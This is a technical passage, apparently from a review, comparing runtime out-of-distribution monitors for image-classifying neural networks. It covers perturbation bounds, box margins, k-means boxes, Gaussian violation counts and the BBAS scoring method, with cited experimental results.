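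In return, the method guarantees that the monitor does not warn about an input if every value at the chosen layer lies within Δ of the corresponding value for one training image. A radius can't guarantee this, because even a tiny change may flip more than γ neurons. But the guarantee doesn't cover every change that looks small. Moving a car a few pixels to the left changes some pixels from black to white, which is far beyond any practical Δ.

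In the laboratory test, a network steered a vehicle by placing waypoints on camera images. The best ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.62%, and the perturbation method reduced it to 0.125%. At 10 images per second, that is 45 false alarms an hour instead of 223. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track remained "roughly the same", but gives no detection rates. He also reports that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning. He doesn't specify the number of images, the value of Δ, or whether the monitors in this test recorded bits or ranges of values. The result is promising, but without these details it doesn't show that the method beats a well-chosen radius.

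### Boxes with a margin

The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the correctly classified training images of a class. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, and the monitor accepts an input only if all its neuron values lie inside the box. The exact box never rejects an image used to build it, but a new image of the same class triggers a warning if it pushes even one neuron slightly above its recorded maximum.

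A margin widens every range. If a neuron's range runs from L to U and has half-width r = (U − L)/2, a relative margin m changes the test to

$$L_i - m\,r_i \;\le\; v_i \;\le\; U_i + m\,r_i \quad\text{for every neuron } i.$$

With m = 0.1, a neuron whose values ran from 0 to 10 may reach 10.5, and one whose values ran from 0 to 0.2 may reach 0.21. All neurons can exceed their old ranges at once, but only slightly. By contrast, a Hamming radius of 1 lets one neuron switch state, however far its value moves, and allows no other neuron to switch.

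A relative margin does nothing for a ReLU neuron that was off in all training images of the class. The neuron's range runs from 0 to 0, so its half-width and margin are both zero, and any positive value still triggers a warning. A fixed margin, such as 0.5 for every neuron, avoids this but may be far too wide for neurons with small values.

Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on five digit classes, left out the other five, and found that a margin of 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. They took this value from the test results, so new digits would probably still cause a few false alarms. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they widened the boxes by 10% and also used fewer, larger clusters, so we can't tell how much the margin contributed.

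Another of their tests is more informative about how much detection is lost by adding tolerance. They enlarged the boxes just enough to contain the ordinary test images as well. This removed the false alarms by construction, and detection often hardly changed. The result suggests adding the patterns of more ordinary images to a Hamming monitor's stored set instead of raising γ. The accepted set would then grow only where ordinary images have occurred.

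Henzinger and colleagues also plotted their boxes next to the on/off monitor for digits and clothing. The boxes covered four layers of the digit network while the on/off monitor covered one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ranges instead of bits.

### Several boxes per class

Suppose two neurons are either both near 0 or both near 5 when the input is a car. A single box covers the range from 0 to 5 for each neuron, so it also accepts an input with values 0 and 5, even though no car produced that combination. An exact check on bits would reject this input because it compares whole combinations. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) calls such empty regions in a box "white space".

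Clustering gives boxes some of this ability. Henzinger and colleagues use k-means to group the training images of each class by their neuron values, then build one box per group. K-means assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, and they increase k until another cluster brings little improvement. An input passes if it fits any box of the predicted class. In the example, two small boxes around (0, 0) and (5, 5) replace the large one.

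They also tried balls and octagons on digits. Balls, which allow the same deviation for every neuron, were too coarse because neurons have different scales. Octagons, which add limits on every pair of neurons, were more precise than boxes in the same layer but took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes in four layers caught more novel digits and gave fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer.

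Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, turned the box test into a score. For a cluster with centre c, the distance of an input with values p is the largest deviation of any neuron, measured in half-widths of the box:

$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|p_i - c_i|}{r_i}.$$

The monitor measures the distance to the nearest cluster of the predicted class and warns when it exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1, roughly the edge of the box, so 1.1 allows a margin of about 10%. A person supplies the correct label after each warning, and the monitor raises the threshold for a class when too many warnings for that class prove unjustified.

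They trained networks on about half the classes of five datasets and measured precision, here the share of warnings that were justified. For comparison, they also tested monitors that used fixed boxes or a threshold on the network's confidence.

| Images | Adjustable distance | Fixed boxes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Clothing | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 75% | 61% | 53% |
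| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The adjustable distance does best in four cases out of five, but precision favors tolerant monitors here, as it did in the 2018 experiments. On letters and digits, the network ended up learning only 42 of the 47 classes with the adjustable distance, but all 47 with either of the two rivals. The adjustable distance may have found fewer new classes because it gave fewer warnings. The fixed boxes also could not adapt, so the table doesn't show how a box with a well-chosen fixed margin would have done.

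### Counting the neurons outside their range

A box rejects an input if a single neuron lies outside its range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, allow a certain number of violations instead. For each class and neuron, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the training values and take μ ± 2σ as the normal range. The monitor warns if more than t neurons are outside:

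$$\#\{\,i : |v_i-\mu_i| > 2\sigma_i\,\} > t.$$

This rule needs its tolerance even on the training images. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, about 5% of them lie outside the range, so with 40 neurons an ordinary image has two violations on average. If the neurons deviated independently, only 13% of ordinary images would have no violations, and 95% would have at most four.

The limit t plays the same role as γ, but the two rules count different events. A neuron that jumps from 1.9 to 190 counts as a violation but doesn't change its bit in the pattern. A neuron with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6 has a normal range from −0.2 to 2.2, so it can switch off without a violation, but switching off adds one to the Hamming distance from every stored pattern in which it is on.

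Hashemi and colleagues measured how well their monitor detected left-out digits using the last four of the network's eight layers. When they monitored several layers, the monitor gave a warning if any one of them exceeded its limit.

| Monitored layers | Detection rate | Share of warnings that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 7 and 8 | 76.4% | 6.8% |
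| 5 to 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

They call the last column the false alarm rate, but it depends on how many novel inputs the test contains. If half the test images were novel, the monitor on layer 8 flagged about 5% of the ordinary ones.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared their monitor with Henzinger's boxes on four datasets, after adjusting t so that both had a similar share of false warnings. Their monitor's detection was mostly similar or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. This is slightly surprising, because it uses one range per neuron and ignores combinations of neurons. A plausible reason is that a single odd training image can stretch a minimum or maximum but hardly moves a mean. Both monitors sometimes detected little or gave many false alarms, which Hashemi and colleagues consider a problem for industrial use.

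Cheng and colleagues point out that judging neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) therefore combine the two approaches, setting Gaussian ranges for each cluster and counting violations. They aim to catch wrong predictions in general, not just novel inputs.

When two neurons are normally both near 0 or both near 5, clusters can detect a mismatch that a single Gaussian misses. A single Gaussian has mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2.5, so its range is −2.5 to 7.5 and the pair (0, 5) causes no violation. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.3, the ranges are −0.6 to 0.6 and 4.4 to 5.6, and the pair causes one violation in either cluster. However, a monitor that tolerates one violation still accepts the pair, as would a Hamming monitor with radius 1.

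### The radius as a count over intervals

Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), the method that Yahiaoui and colleagues published in March 2026, also combines clusters with a count, but uses minimum–maximum ranges. Its score is the smallest number of violations over all clusters of the predicted class:

$$\text{count}(x)=\min_{c}\;\#\{\,i : \phi_i(x)\notin[L_{c,i},\,U_{c,i}]\,\}.$$

Here φᵢ(x) is the i-th monitored variable, and L and U are its lowest and highest values in cluster c.

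The nearest Hamming distance is a special case of this score. If the variables are on/off bits and each cluster holds one training image, every range contains a single value, 0 or 1, and the count is the number of differing bits. The threshold on the count is then γ. If a cluster holds both 11000 and 11010, the range of the fourth bit becomes 0 to 1, so that bit never adds to the count. Clustering therefore also frees bits, but based on several similar training images instead of a calculated bound.

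In practice, most of the variables are numeric values rather than bits. For each monitored channel of a convolutional layer, BBAS records the smallest value, the largest value and the share of positions where the channel is on. It also records the neuron values of the last hidden layer, and rescales everything except the shares so that overall brightness or contrast matters less. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, which gives 22 boxes per class for CIFAR-100, with its 500 images per class. Scoring the images took 0.8 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for running the network on them.

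Yahiaoui and colleagues tested which variables matter, using the count as the score. The figures are AUROC values. "Distant" novelties are images such as house numbers and textures, while "similar" ones are photographs of other classes.

| Variables | CIFAR-10, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-100, distant | CIFAR-100, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
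| Share of positions that are on | 95.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| Channel minimum | 94.3% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
| Channel maximum | 93.3% | 89.7% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| All combined | 94.5% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The second row is the most relevant to Hamming monitors because its variable, the share of positions that are on, is the closest to an on/off bit. It gives the best result in the table on distant novelties for CIFAR-10 and the worst on similar ones for CIFAR-100. It seems that knowing whether features are present works well for detecting distant novelties, but that telling apart a hundred classes and their close relatives also requires knowing how strongly the features respond. The evidence is indirect because a share is finer than a bit, but it fits the idea that bits lose more on subtle novelties.

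### How many, or how far?

BBAS also has a distance score, which adds up how far each variable lies outside its range and again uses the total for the nearest cluster. The two scores can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a monitor covers 40 neurons and receives three inputs.

| Input | Neurons outside their range | Excess of each | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a roof box | 1 | 8 | 8 |
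| Car at dusk | 30 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Scooter | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

A limit of three neurons accepts the car with the roof box and rejects the car at dusk. A limit of 4 on the total excess and a fixed margin of 0.2 on every range both do the opposite. No single limit on the count, the total or the margin accepts both cars and rejects the scooter.

The choice made little difference on real images. The next table gives AUROC values from OpenOOD for two BBAS scores, a variant of the count, and the best other detector in the paper's comparison. RMDS is a refined Mahalanobis detector, GEN works on class probabilities, and SCALE rescales the activations before computing its score.

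| Training images and novelties | Count | Distance | Weighted count | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distant | 94.5% | 95.2% | 94.5% | 93.5% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100, distant | 88.0% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 82.9% (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200, distant | 91.5% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 94.0% (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, distant | 91.8% | 91.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% (SCALE) |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.6% (KNN) |
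| CIFAR-100, similar | 77.5% | 77.3% | 80.0% | 81.3% (GEN) |
| ImageNet-200, similar | 79.9% | 79.9% | 83.6% | 84.8% (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, similar | 75.5% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 81.4% (SCALE) |

In Yahiaoui and colleagues' averages before rounding, the count has a higher AUROC than the distance score in five of the eight rows, and the gap is never larger than 1.3 points. These results don't support their description of the distance score as typically slightly stronger. Once a monitor has suitable ranges, counting violations loses almost nothing compared with measuring them. If a Hamming monitor performs worse than BBAS, the counting is probably not the cause, and the reduction to one bit per neuron is a more likely one.

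The weighted count accounts for uncertainty about the class by calculating the count for every class and averaging the results, using the network's class probabilities as weights. If an image is 1 violation from the nearest car cluster and 12 from the nearest truck cluster, its score is about 1.1 when the network assigns 99% to car and 1% to truck, and 5.4 when it assigns 60% and 40%. This weighting raised AUROC by about 3 points or more on both ImageNet collections and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. Part of the gain may come from adding the network's confidence to the score. A Hamming monitor could weight its nearest distances in the same way, but it would have to search every class.

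Part of BBAS's lead on inputs far from the training data comes from the extra layers. With only the last hidden layer, its count does about as well as KNN, which usually uses that layer alone and reaches 93.0% and 82.4% on the two CIFAR collections. The ablation and the final comparison use the same test images, which could slightly inflate BBAS's results, but the effect should be small because its default settings were not the best ones in the ablation.

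BBAS also worked on two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using the output of the last block. On similar novelties, the plain count reached 82.0% on ViT-B/16 and 81.3% on Swin-T, compared with 80.1% and 79.0% for the best rivals. Weighting raised the results to 82.3% and 83.0%. On distant novelties, the plain count was about 2.4 points behind ViM on both networks. Ranges don't depend on a neuron having a natural "off" state, so they apply to transformers more easily than on/off bits do.

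### Matching the rule to the variation

A Hamming radius is useful when ordinary inputs, such as the car with the roof box, switch a few neurons and the developer can't predict which ones or by how much. If the layer has many large values that vary without crossing the cut-off, that variation doesn't change the bits, so raising γ to allow for it would only admit more patterns.

Perturbation bounds are the better choice for small changes to the input, such as sensor noise or slightly different light. They put the tolerance exactly where such changes can have an effect, and an engineer can relate Δ to a camera's specifications. They don't help with a new viewing angle or a new model of car.

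A margin on each range works better when many neurons drift moderately at once, as they might at dusk, while a count over ranges works better when a few neurons go far outside their ranges and the rest stay normal. If a system meets both kinds of variation, a developer could set a small margin and a small count, and accept an input that passes either test. In the example above, a margin of 0.2 or a limit of three neurons would accept both cars and still reject the scooter. Each test needs its own threshold, and the combined rule's false-alarm rate, measured on held-out inputs, has to stay within the allowed limit.
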